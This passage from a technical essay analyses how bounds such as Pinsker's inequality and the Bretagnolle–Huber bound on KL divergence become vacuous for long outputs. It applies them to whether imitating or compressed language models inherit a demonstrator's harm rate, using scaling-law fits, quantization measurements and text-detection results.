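If the per-token KL is ε and the per-token TV is τ, the coupling bound is the smaller one up to a length of ε/(2τ²) tokens. For the first token of the email example, this length is 1.1, so Pinsker's inequality gives the smaller bound from the second token on. For the rare token, it is about 45,000, by which point both bounds are far above 1. Li and colleagues use the same crossover for a bound that switches between the two methods along a sequence. They note that Pinsker's inequality is loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens.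 Their example comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. A rounding error can change which parts are used, and a token's probability can then drop from 0.9 to about 0.001. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the TV is 0.9, but the KL is 5.9 nats and Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1.7.

The coupling bound is hard to use for imitation of humans because training doesn't reveal the per-token TV. If we know only ε, the best bound on the average per-token TV is √(ε/2), and summing over T tokens gives T√(ε/2) again.

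When both parties are models, we need neither inequality, because Price and colleagues' sampling method estimates the TV directly. It averages 1 − Q(x)/P(x) over outputs from P, counting negative values as zero. By their formula, 738 outputs are enough to estimate the TV to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however long the outputs are.

### The Bretagnolle–Huber bound

Pinsker's bound keeps growing with K, although TV can't exceed 1. In 1978 Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published a bound without this defect:

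TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−K))

The proof uses the overlap between the two distributions. If we take the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) for every output and add these up, we get 1 − TV. Taking the larger each time gives 1 + TV. The product of the two sums is 1 − TV², and two standard inequalities (Cauchy–Schwarz, then Jensen) limit it from below:

1 − TV² ≥ (Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))² ≥ e^(−K)

Rearranging gives the bound. The sum in the middle equals 1 − H²/2, where H² is the squared Hellinger distance.

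Neither this bound nor Pinsker's inequality is the best possible. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, derives a formula for the largest TV possible between two distributions at a given K. It has no simple closed form but is easy to evaluate numerically. The last column below gives its values.

| K (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
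| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.308 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 4 | 1.414 | 0.991 | 0.982 |

For small K, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is looser than Pinsker's by a factor of up to √2. It becomes tighter at K ≈ 1.6, a threshold that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also gives. At that point, both bounds are already 0.89.

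Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound because it is never vacuous, which matters for many purposes in statistics. Suppose we want to tell the fair coin from the 51% coin with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error. The TV between the two sequences of tosses then has to be almost exactly 1, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.999999 matters. Pinsker's inequality implies only that K must be about 2 or more, which takes about 10,000 tosses. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound shows that we need at least 62,000.

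For inherited harm, we care about how far TV is from 0. If the demonstrator does harm once in a million outputs and the TV bound is 0.99, the imitator might do harm in 99% of its outputs. The bound rules out an imitator that does harm every time, but that guarantee is too weak to justify deploying it.

A better inequality wouldn't help much, as the last column shows. Consider an imitator that behaves exactly like the demonstrator with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and otherwise writes something the demonstrator never would. Its forward KL is exactly 4 nats, and its TV from the demonstrator is 0.982. If we know only that K is 4, we can't rule out this imitator. A tighter bound would require other information about P and Q, such as the reverse KL, which is infinite here.

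### Trust Region Masking: a "non-vacuous" bound above 1

A published example from reinforcement learning shows how much the order of operations matters. During this training, one program generates outputs and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The trainer uses the generated outputs to estimate how much the average reward would change under the updated model. Li and colleagues bound the error of this estimate for rewards between 0 and 1. Their method, Trust Region Masking, discards outputs based on a per-token KL threshold.

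They work out their bounds for outputs of 4,096 tokens and a maximum per-token KL of 0.0001:

| Bound | How it limits the change in prefixes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Pinsker on each token, then add | 1,677 |
| Coupling | The same, capped at 1 | 113.8 |
| Pinsker-marginal | Add the KLs, then Pinsker | 35.0 |
| Mixed | Pinsker on a whole-output KL of 0.01 | 8.2 |
| Mixed, using TV | A whole-output TV of 0.05 | 4.1 |

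Each bound multiplies two factors at every position and adds up the products. The first factor is an upper limit on how much the update changes the expected reward from that token, and the second is an upper limit on how much the distribution of prefixes has shifted by then. The classical and Pinsker-marginal bounds differ only in how they calculate the second factor. The Pinsker-marginal bound does the same operations in a different order, which makes it 48 times smaller.

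The mixed bound of 8.2 also assumes that the whole-output KL is 0.01 nats. If every token's KL were at the maximum of 0.0001, the whole-output KL would be 0.41 nats, about 40 times larger, and the mixed bound would be 52, which is worse than the Pinsker-marginal bound. The figure of 4.1 depends on further assumptions about TV, including a per-token maximum of 0.005. These values are illustrative, not measured.

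Li and colleagues say that their method enables the first "non-vacuous" guarantees of steady improvement for long outputs. They call the classical value of 1,677 vacuous because the maximum reward is 1, but by that standard every value in their table is vacuous. The guarantee is that an update improves the model if the estimated improvement exceeds the bound. Since the average reward can't rise by more than 1, an estimate above 4.1 would overstate the improvement by more than 3.1, so the guarantee would apply only when the estimate is badly wrong.

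The bounds do fall below 1 in easier cases. For example, with the same per-token maximum, the Pinsker-marginal bound is below 1 for outputs of up to 383 tokens. But in one of Li and colleagues' successful experiments, the threshold was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the table, which would make the Pinsker-marginal bound about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens. Training was stable and scores on a mathematics test improved, which is evidence that the method works but not that the guarantee explains why. In the abstract of the version they presented at ICML 2026, they write more modestly that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

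None of these values bounds harm. If no token's KL exceeds 0.0001, as before, the TV between whole outputs of 4,096 tokens is at most 0.45, so the average reward and the probability of any harm event can each change by at most 0.45. Guaranteeing that an update improves the model is harder than guaranteeing that it doesn't make the model much worse, because the first guarantee adds up an error at every position, while the second needs only the distance between whole outputs.

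## At what length the bound stops saying anything

The chain rule gives K = Tε, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into TV ≤ √(Tε/2). The right-hand side grows with the square root of the length, so for any ε above zero it eventually reaches 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for T gives the vacuous length:

T = 2/ε

TV never exceeds 1, so from this length on the inequality holds for any two distributions. The demonstrator and the imitator may still be close, but the bound no longer shows that they are.

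The same step with a stricter target τ gives the length up to which we can guarantee that TV stays at or below τ:

T = 2τ²/ε

| ε (nats per token) | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 200 |

All lengths are in tokens. A length below 1 means the guarantee fails on the first token. Each column corresponds to a fixed limit on total KL: 2 nats for τ = 1, 0.02 nats for τ = 0.1 and 0.0002 nats for τ = 0.01. Total KL adds up across tokens, so longer outputs use more of that limit.

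Li and colleagues use the same threshold in their work on reinforcement learning, where they call a maximum per-token KL of up to 2/T the "small-divergence regime". For outputs of 4,096 tokens, that limit is about 0.0005 nats. Switching to the Bretagnolle–Huber bound would not help much, because although it never reaches 1, it is 0.93 at the length where the original bound becomes vacuous.

### The useful length is much shorter

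The bound becomes too weak to support a safety argument long before it reaches 1. At half the length where it reaches 1, it is 0.71, so even if the demonstrator never does harm, the imitator could do harm in up to 71% of its outputs without violating the bound.

TV has to be judged against the rate of harm someone will tolerate. Suppose a support chatbot imitates staff who leak a customer's private data in one reply out of 10,000, and the company would accept two in 10,000. The inherited harm bound is P(A) + TV, so TV can be at most 0.0001, which the bound guarantees only up to a length of 0.00000002/ε. With an ε of one millionth of a nat, the bound becomes vacuous at two million tokens, but it guarantees the company's limit only up to 0.02 tokens. For replies of 200 tokens, ε would have to be 0.0000000001 or less.

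The square in 2τ²/ε is responsible for this. If we tolerate ten times less harm, the guaranteed length becomes a hundred times shorter.

### Estimates of ε for human text

Because the training loss doesn't reveal ε for human text, we have to estimate it, and the best available estimates come from scaling laws.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

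loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The two fractions shrink towards zero as the model and the data grow. The constant, 1.69 nats per token, is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Later papers call it the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues say it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. If that is right, the two fractions add up to ε, the excess of the loss over the entropy.

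The paper also introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 0.083 + 0.163, or about 0.25 nats. The vacuous length is 8 tokens, about one short sentence.

Later work has revised these constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data, and two 2026 papers refitted it. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both exponents are one third and fit only the other constants. They also apply their formula to Farseer, a separate family of models. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, let the exponents vary. The table gives each formula's value for a model of Chinchilla's size.

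| Fit | Irreducible loss | Excess loss (ε) | Vacuous length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.247 | 8 |
| Liu and Gore, Chinchilla data | 1.76 | 0.187 | 11 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, Chinchilla data | 1.82 | 0.156 | 13 |
| Liu and Gore, Farseer data | 1.54 | 0.162 | 12 |

With larger models, the bound stays informative for longer outputs, but only up to a few dozen tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, Liu and Gore's Farseer formula gives an excess of 0.063 nats per token, so the bound becomes vacuous at 32 tokens. Under their exponents, halving that excess takes eight times as many parameters and eight times as much data.

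### The irreducible loss is an extrapolation

All of these values of ε depend on extrapolation, because the irreducible loss is the value of a curve at infinity and the curve can only be fitted to finite models. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the runs used to fit the 2022 formula went up to a little over 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so even Chinchilla is well outside their range.

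In the first three rows of the table, the irreducible and excess losses add up to nearly the same predicted total for Chinchilla (1.94, 1.95 and 1.97 nats), but the excess alone ranges from 0.156 to 0.247 nats. The data constrain the total fairly well, but they constrain the split between entropy and error, which we need, much less tightly.

Two studies also raise doubts about the formula itself. Barkeshli and colleagues found that a small neural network predicted held-out Chinchilla runs with about half the formula's squared error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula extrapolates from smaller runs to larger ones, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power grew.

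A different problem probably makes the estimates of ε too low. If every model in a family shares some weakness, their losses level off above the true entropy, and the fit treats the shared weakness as irreducible. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models with at most 100 tokens of context, and the same type of formula gave an irreducible loss of 2.80 nats. The text differed from Chinchilla's, but a model with more context could predict much of what these models couldn't. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a new attention mechanism, cites studies in which most improvements to models and training methods change only the constant term. These improvements can't change the entropy of the text, so the constant in those fits must have included something else. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) accordingly treats any such fit as valid only for one family of architectures, one training distribution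 and one training recipe.

Barkeshli and colleagues say that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generative model behind it. On this view, ε for human text depends partly on how we define P.

These uncertainties are large, but they don't change the conclusion. The vacuous length would reach 1,000 tokens only if ε were as low as 0.002 nats. For that, the estimate for the trillion-parameter model would have to be about 30 times too high, and the estimates for Chinchilla about 80 to 120 times too high.

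The difficulty also affects guarantees unrelated to harm. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a model that makes many attempts at a task and keeps the best one. They first derive a simple rule for how many attempts the model needs to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, and this number grows exponentially with K. With an ε of 0.063 and 1,000-token answers, K is 63 nats, and the model would need more than 10⁵⁰ attempts to come within 50 percentage points of the demonstrator's success rate. They conclude that such a rule is useless for long sequences and look for a better measure than KL.

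### Measurements of ε for compressed copies

When the demonstrator is itself a model, we know its probabilities and can measure ε directly. The easiest case is a model and its compressed copy. This case also matters in practice, because a developer might test the original for safety and then serve the cheaper copy to users. An inherited harm bound with the original as P and the copy as Q would extend the test results to the copy.

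Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *SHq*, Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026) quantized five models with 16-bit weights and 3 to 35 billion parameters. They computed the forward KL between each original's and its quantized copy's next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, and averaged it over 500,000 tokens of educational web text. The results below are for Qwen3.8-27B, quantized with their own choice of rounding values and GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts later weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

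| Bits per weight | ε (nats) | Vacuous length | Length for TV ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.195 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0385 | 52 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 214 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0027 | 738 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 1,724 | 17 |

(Shared scaling factors add another half a bit per weight.)

These copies work very well in ordinary use. The 4-bit versions that Helcig and colleagues tested scored within 0.9 percentage points of the originals, averaged over six benchmarks. But the bound for the 4-bit copy in the table becomes vacuous after about a paragraph of text. For NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, ε ranged from 0.018 to 0.053 nats across the five models, so the bound became vacuous after 38 to 110 tokens.

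Compressing the cache of intermediate results instead of the weights gives similar figures. *D-Quant* (2026) compares two ways of doing this on 8-billion-parameter models. After a context of 2,048 tokens, the average KL over the next 256 positions was between 0.031 and 0.082 nats. Even at the lower figure, the bound would be vacuous after 64 positions. For the fourfold compression that Yao and colleagues measured, at 0.023 nats per token, it would be vacuous after 87 tokens.

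The weight-quantization and *D-Quant* papers measured KL on existing documents, but the chain rule requires prefixes generated by P, which here is the original model. Multiplying their ε by T therefore only approximates the KL between whole outputs. The true value could be smaller because a model's own text is often more predictable than web text, but a few badly handled contexts could make it larger.

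Such contexts occur in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, reproduced a failure in which reasoning models based on Qwen2 collapse without an error message when their cache is stored at 8 bits. Keeping the first layer's cache at 16 bits fixed the problem. A similar model based on Llama did not collapse. We therefore can't infer much about one model from an ε measured on another, even if the compression method is the same.

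A model's compressed copy has the same training and almost the same weights. If the bound is uninformative for a few pages of the copy's text, it is unlikely to be informative at that length for a model that imitates people, because that model's ε is probably at least 50 times that of the 6-bit copy.

### Many episodes on many copies

So far T has been the length of one output, but a developer may run many copies of a model, each of which handles many tasks. If M copies each run E independent episodes of T tokens, the KLs add up to METε, and the bound on the TV between everything the imitators write and everything the demonstrators would have written is

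TV ≤ √(METε/2)

For a given ε, the bound depends only on the total number of tokens. A million outputs of 1,000 tokens contain a billion tokens, so ε must be below 2 billionths for the bound to exclude anything. The 6-bit copy's ε is about 600,000 times too large, and the estimate for a trillion-parameter model of human text is about 30 million times too large.

This calculation combines the question of whether at least one output is harmful with the question of what fraction of outputs is harmful, and the two need separate answers.

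The joint bound applies to the first question, because "at least one of these million outputs is harmful" is an event in the joint distribution. If the demonstrator does harm once in a million outputs, even a perfect imitator has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in a million. The joint TV limits how far the imitator's chance can exceed the demonstrator's.

For the second question, we don't need the joint distribution. The expected fraction of harmful outputs is the average of each output's own probability of harm, and if every output has the distribution Q, that average is Q(A). It is therefore at most

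P(A) + √(Tε/2)

however many copies are running. Price and colleagues point out that a limit on TV also limits the change in any fixed evaluation metric, and the fraction of harmful outputs is one such metric.

Suppose ε is one millionth of a nat and each output has 1,000 tokens. The TV for one output is then at most about 0.022. The bound for all the outputs taken together becomes vacuous at 2,000 outputs, but the expected fraction of harmful outputs exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about 2.2 percentage points, however many outputs there are. The possible number of extra harmful outputs still grows with the total, and in a million outputs 2.2 percentage points would be about 22,000.

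The two questions also place very different demands on ε. For outputs of 1,000 tokens:

| Guarantee | Largest ε allowed |
|---|---|
| The expected harmful fraction rises by at most 1 percentage point | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The joint bound for a million outputs is below 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The chance of any harm in a million outputs rises by at most 1 percentage point | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The expected harmful fraction rises by at most one in a million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

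The last row is the strictest because Pinsker's inequality is very loose for tiny probabilities. Adding up the KL over all the tokens before taking a single square root gives a tighter bound for ruling out one extra harmful output in a million.

At realistic values of ε, the bound is still too loose to be useful when we ask about the fraction. The TV bound is already 0.76 for a single 1,000-token output from the 6-bit copy, and an output of that length from an imitator of human text is far longer than the length at which the bound becomes vacuous. The only advantage of asking about the fraction is that the bound no longer gets looser as the number of copies grows.

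### Shared prompts and shared weights

The formula METε assumes that the episodes are independent. The bound on the expected fraction doesn't, because an average of probabilities is the same whether or not the outputs are related. But the expected fraction is only a good guide to the actual fraction if the outputs are mostly independent. If each of a million independent outputs has a 2% chance of being harmful, the actual fraction will almost certainly be between 1.9% and 2.1%, whereas if the outputs are related it could be nearly anything.

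Outputs can be related because they share a prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always makes the imitator do harm and all the others are safe. A million outputs could come from a million separate prompts, or from fewer prompts that each go to many copies of the imitator.

| Different prompts | Outputs per prompt | Chance of any harm | Expected fraction | Average number of harmful outputs, if any |
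|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | almost 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1,600 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

Sharing prompts makes harm less likely to occur at all, but much more widespread when it does. Neither the expected fraction nor the total KL reflects this. The expected fraction is the same in every row, and the total KL is still the number of outputs times the average KL per output, because the prompts cancel when they are the same on both sides of the comparison.

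Copies that share weights still fail independently, as the formula requires, as long as each has its own task and random numbers. But the developers don't know exactly which Q they have. If they think there is a 1% chance that training produced a model that always does harm in a certain situation, then given what they know, the copies' failures in that situation are almost perfectly correlated, and they should expect either all the copies to fail or none. A million human employees would rarely all fail in the same way, because they have different characters.

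The demonstrator's outputs can be dependent too, and then the total KL is larger than METε. Suppose half of all letter writers always lie and half never do, while an imitator decides independently for each letter and lies half the time. For a single letter, the two distributions are identical and K is zero. Over ten letters, a randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of lying at least once, and the imitator has a 99.9% chance. The KL over the ten letters together is 9 ln 2, about 6.2 nats, even though the expected fraction of lies is 50% for both.

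## Whether long outputs really differ that much

If the upper bound on TV is 1, either Pinsker's inequality is too weak to show that the demonstrator and the imitator are close, or their long outputs really have almost nothing in common. To find out which, we also need a lower bound on TV.

### A lower bound on the distance

As in the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, we start from the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV. The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

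1 − TV(P, Q) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) ≤ Σ √(P(x)Q(x))

Suppose the demonstrator draws each token independently from a distribution p, and the imitator draws each token independently from q. Then P(x)Q(x) is a product with one factor per token, so the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all sequences x of T tokens is ρ^T, where ρ is the sum of √(p(a)q(a)) over single tokens a. ρ is 1 if p and q are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so any difference between them makes the overlap shrink exponentially with length. With ρ = 0.99, the overlap is at most 0.37 after 100 tokens and at most about 0.00004 after 1,000.

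Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, use the same step and pair it with the upper bound from the Bretagnolle–Huber proof:

1 − ρ^T ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − ρ^(2T))

Both sides tend to 1 as T grows. So for independent tokens with a fixed difference, the TV itself does not stay low, and no tighter inequality could keep its bound low at every length.

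### The fair coin and the 51% coin

The fair coin and the coin that lands heads 51% of the time show how quickly this happens. Here ε is about 0.0002 nats and ρ is about 0.99995. We can calculate the true TV from the number of heads, which contains all the evidence about which coin was tossed. In 10,000 tosses, the fair coin averages 5,000 heads and the other coin 5,100, each with a standard deviation of about 50. The best rule is to guess the 51% coin whenever there are more than 5,050 heads. The 51% coin gives more than 5,050 heads about 84% of the time and the fair coin about 16%, and the difference, 0.68, is the TV.

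| Tosses | Lower bound, 1 − ρ^T | True TV | Pinsker's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 40,000 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 2.00 (so 1) |
| 100,000 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 3.16 (so 1) |

For short sequences, the true TV is about 80% of Pinsker's bound. The bound reaches 0.5 at 2,500 tosses and the true TV reaches 0.5 at about 4,500, so even an exact bound would not double the usable length. The growth of the true TV limits that length more than the looseness of the bound does.

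The same calculation works whenever the total KL is the sum of many small, independent differences. TV is then approximately

2Φ(√(K/2)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At the vacuous length this gives 0.68, and at four times that length it gives 0.95. If human text behaved like coin tosses, the trillion-parameter imitator with an estimated ε of 0.063 would be at 0.68 after 32 tokens and at 0.95 after 127.

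TV can also grow faster than this for the same per-token TV. A fair coin and a 51% coin have a TV of 0.01 on each toss, as do a coin that never lands heads and one that lands heads 1% of the time. After 100 tosses, the TV is 0.08 for the first pair but 0.63 for the second, where a single head is enough to identify the coin. In Avital and colleagues' formula for coins, TV grows in proportion to T while the outcome that separates the coins is still rare in the whole sequence, and in proportion to √T once it is common.

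### Differences that do not persist

The coins differ on every toss. Suppose instead that the demonstrator and the imitator differ only on the first word of a letter. The demonstrator opens with "Dear" 70% of the time and "Hi" 30%, while the imitator opens with "Dear" 60% and "Hi" 40%. After either opening, they continue in exactly the same way.

The TV is then 0.1 for a letter of any length. The rest of the letter may depend heavily on the opening, with formal letters following "Dear" and chatty ones following "Hi", but once the opening is known, the rest gives no further evidence about which model wrote it. K is 0.0216 nats at any length, and Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.104. The average per-token KL, ε, falls as the letter gets longer, so the length at which the bound becomes vacuous, 2/ε, is always about 93 times the letter's length, and the letter can reach it only if new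 differences keep appearing.

Differences can also fade gradually. Suppose the imitator's coin has an excess probability of heads of 0.01 on the first toss, 0.005 on the second and 0.01/t on toss t. The differences never reach zero, but the upper bound above (with a separate ρ for each toss) keeps TV below 0.013 however many tosses there are. For independent tokens, if neither party ever rules out a token that the other might write, TV tends to 1 when the sum of the per-token squared Hellinger distances is infinite and stays below 1 when it is finite.

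Real tokens depend on each other, so a constant average ε is not enough to push TV to 1. For that, the difference has to persist along nearly every text. In the earlier rare-context example, TV never exceeds 0.001, however much KL accumulates.

In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) study a test that computes a text's probability under each of two models and picks the model that gives the higher one. They prove that the chances of a false alarm and of a missed detection both fall exponentially with the text's length, even when each token depends on everything before it. The proof assumes that the average per-token KL along the text, in both directions, is almost always above some minimum, and that every token's probability is either zero or at least some small floor. For any test, the two chances add up to at least 1 − TV, so TV must tend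 to 1 as the text gets longer.

The proof's constants are very conservative. With a minimum KL of 0.063 nats, a probability floor of one in a million and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof guarantees nothing until the text has more than 20 million tokens. It therefore establishes the limit TV approaches, but how quickly TV approaches that limit has to be measured.

### Two engines running the same model

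Price and colleagues measured sequence-level TV for two production inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, which are programs that run a model's weights to generate text. Both ran the same weights, from a small open model called Qwen3-0.6B, so any difference between their outputs came from how they did the arithmetic, such as the order of additions and the rounding of intermediate results.

They used a symmetric version of their sampling method, with half the outputs from each engine, and averaged

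|P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x))

An output counts as 0 if it is equally likely under both engines, 1/3 if it is twice as likely under one as under the other, and 1 if only one engine could produce it.

P(x) and Q(x) are calculated from the engines' token probabilities. Both engines have a built-in function for scoring a finished text, but it runs different code from text generation. On SGLang, it gave zero probability to 37% of the outputs that SGLang had just written. Price and colleagues instead replayed each text through the normal generation process, forcing the engine to choose the recorded token at every step and noting the probability it had computed. An engine's probabilities can also vary between identical runs, which makes the engine appear to differ from itself, so they replayed each text several times and averaged. In the main test, this variation was about 0.03% per token, far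 too little to explain the results.

Each engine generated 512 stories of 500 tokens about a robot learning to paint, with each token chosen from the 20 most probable. The estimated total variation distance (TV) was 0.586, so someone guessing which engine generated a story would be right at most about 79% of the time.

| Test | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Story, 500 tokens, top 20 tokens | 0.586 |
| Computer code instead of a story | 0.37 |
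| Top 5 tokens | 0.86 |
| Top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| Same stories, rescored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same stories, rescored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |
| Separate run, first 500 tokens | 0.541 |
| Separate run, all 2,000 tokens | 0.677 |

About half of the 0.586 came from stories containing at least one token that the other engine's top-20 cut-off excluded. A tiny rounding difference can move a token from 20th place to 21st, which changes its probability from small to zero. One such token makes the KL infinite. When the cut-off was widened to the top 100 tokens, this part fell to 0.06, and the part from tokens that both engines allowed rose to 0.39.

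The distance grew with length within the main test. The separate run of 2,000 tokens also suggests that distance grows with length, but it is weaker evidence. Its texts did not all fit in memory at once, so SGLang grouped them differently when generating and when scoring. As a result, SGLang gave zero probability to 52% of its own full-length outputs, and part of the 0.677 distance comes from this mismatch.

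A batch is a group of texts the engine processes together, and its size affects the rounding. Price and colleagues kept the original stories and changed only the scoring, so neither batch figure is the TV between engines that generate text at that batch size. They also scored with the top 100 tokens instead of the top 20, which probably accounts for part of the fall from 0.586.

The coin formula fits these results surprisingly well. On story tokens that both engines allowed, the difference in log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.051. For small differences, the KL is about half the square of the standard deviation, which is 0.0013 nats per token, or 0.65 nats over 500 tokens. The formula then gives a TV of 0.43, close to the 0.45 that Price and colleagues measured with the top 100 tokens, where the cut-off matters little. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.57, so here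 too the bound is large mainly because the distance is large.

### Detecting machine-written text

When a model imitates people, we can't compute P(x), but any detector of machine-written text gives a lower bound on TV. The texts it flags form an event, so TV is at least the share of machine texts flagged minus the share of human texts flagged.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that machine text will become impossible to detect as models improve and TV becomes small. If TV is 0.1, even the best detector has little more than a 59% chance of ranking a random machine text above a random human one. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit applies to a single sample. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, and the TV between two collections of independent posts tends to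 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that around 1/δ² samples are needed, where δ is the TV for one sample. This is the right order for telling the fair coin from the 51% coin, but around 1/δ samples can be enough, as in the example of the coin that never lands heads.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derives a similar rule for tokens within one text. Many detectors score each token and take the average. The length of text they need grows with the inverse square of the gap between the human and machine averages, so halving the gap quadruples the length. Janga and Zhan also tested three detectors on encyclopaedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine text from two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The best was Binoculars, which compares how well two related models predict a text. Janga and Zhan set its threshold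 separately for each length, aiming to flag 5% of human texts.

| Tokens | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | TV is at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9% | 10.5% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 21.6% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4.1% | 29.3% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 0.52 |

The true TV may be much higher, since no detector is likely to be the best possible test. But the two models had chat training, and they wrote some of the texts by always choosing the most probable token, which people do not do. A pure imitator that samples its tokens might be harder to detect. The figures still suggest that a large TV after a few hundred tokens is realistic, not just a result of loose inequalities.

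Machine text that is partly human-like can still be detected, but detection requires more text. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) considers machine text in which a fraction α of the passages follow the human distribution exactly. Its bound on the error rate falls exponentially with the amount of text, at a rate proportional to (1 − α)², so if half the passages are human-like, the same accuracy takes four times as much text. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) also finds that the number of sentences needed rises with α, even when the sentences depend on each other.

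A short passage can be hard to tell from human text even when the whole output is not. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers tests that use the text so far but classify only the next k tokens. Their average advantage over guessing is at most √(kε/2), whatever the length of the full output. With an ε of 0.001, a test of 20 tokens has an advantage of at most 0.1. For a whole output of 10,000 tokens, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 2.2, which is too large to rule out a test that is almost always right.

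### A different spelling and the same harm

The evidence so far concerns whether we can tell the imitator from the demonstrator, but the differences that reveal an imitator may have nothing to do with harm. Radvand and colleagues cite a study in which detectors labelled between 48% and 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. These detectors were reacting to style, which doesn't show that an essay is dangerous.

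Suppose an imitator matches its demonstrator in everything except spelling. About once every 100 tokens, the text contains a word with two accepted spellings, such as "judgment" and "judgement". The demonstrator picks one at random each time, while the imitator picks the shorter one 90% of the time. The spelling never affects what comes next.

One of these words appears every 100 tokens, and each choice of spelling adds 0.51 nats to K, so ε is 0.0051 nats per token and the bound becomes vacuous after about 390 tokens. The true TV is 0.88 at 1,000 tokens and above 0.9999 at 10,000, where counting the spellings almost always identifies the writer. But if we correct every text to one standard spelling, the two distributions become identical, so P(A) = Q(A) for any harm A that does not depend on spelling.

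Now suppose the choice is whether a 100-token medicine leaflet mentions a serious side effect. The demonstrator leaves it out half the time and the imitator 90% of the time, and the leaflets are otherwise the same. ε, K and the TV at every length are the same as in the spelling example. The harm event is that more than 70 out of 100 leaflets omit the side effect. The demonstrator causes this harm in about 2 of every 100,000 batches of 100 leaflets, and the imitator in almost every batch.

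## Whether more training data removes the dependence on length

The vacuous length assumes a fixed ε, but ε depends on how much data the imitator learned from. Suppose developers train it on n sequences from the demonstrator, each T tokens long. Longer outputs give the imitator more chances to go wrong, but longer training sequences also give it more to learn from. Under some assumptions, these effects cancel, and the upper bound on the TV between whole outputs depends on n but not on T.

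### Where the square of the length comes from

The classical result is much more pessimistic. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on an imitator's extra loss that grows with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability e at each step, measured in situations that the demonstrator reaches, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total loss can then exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²e.

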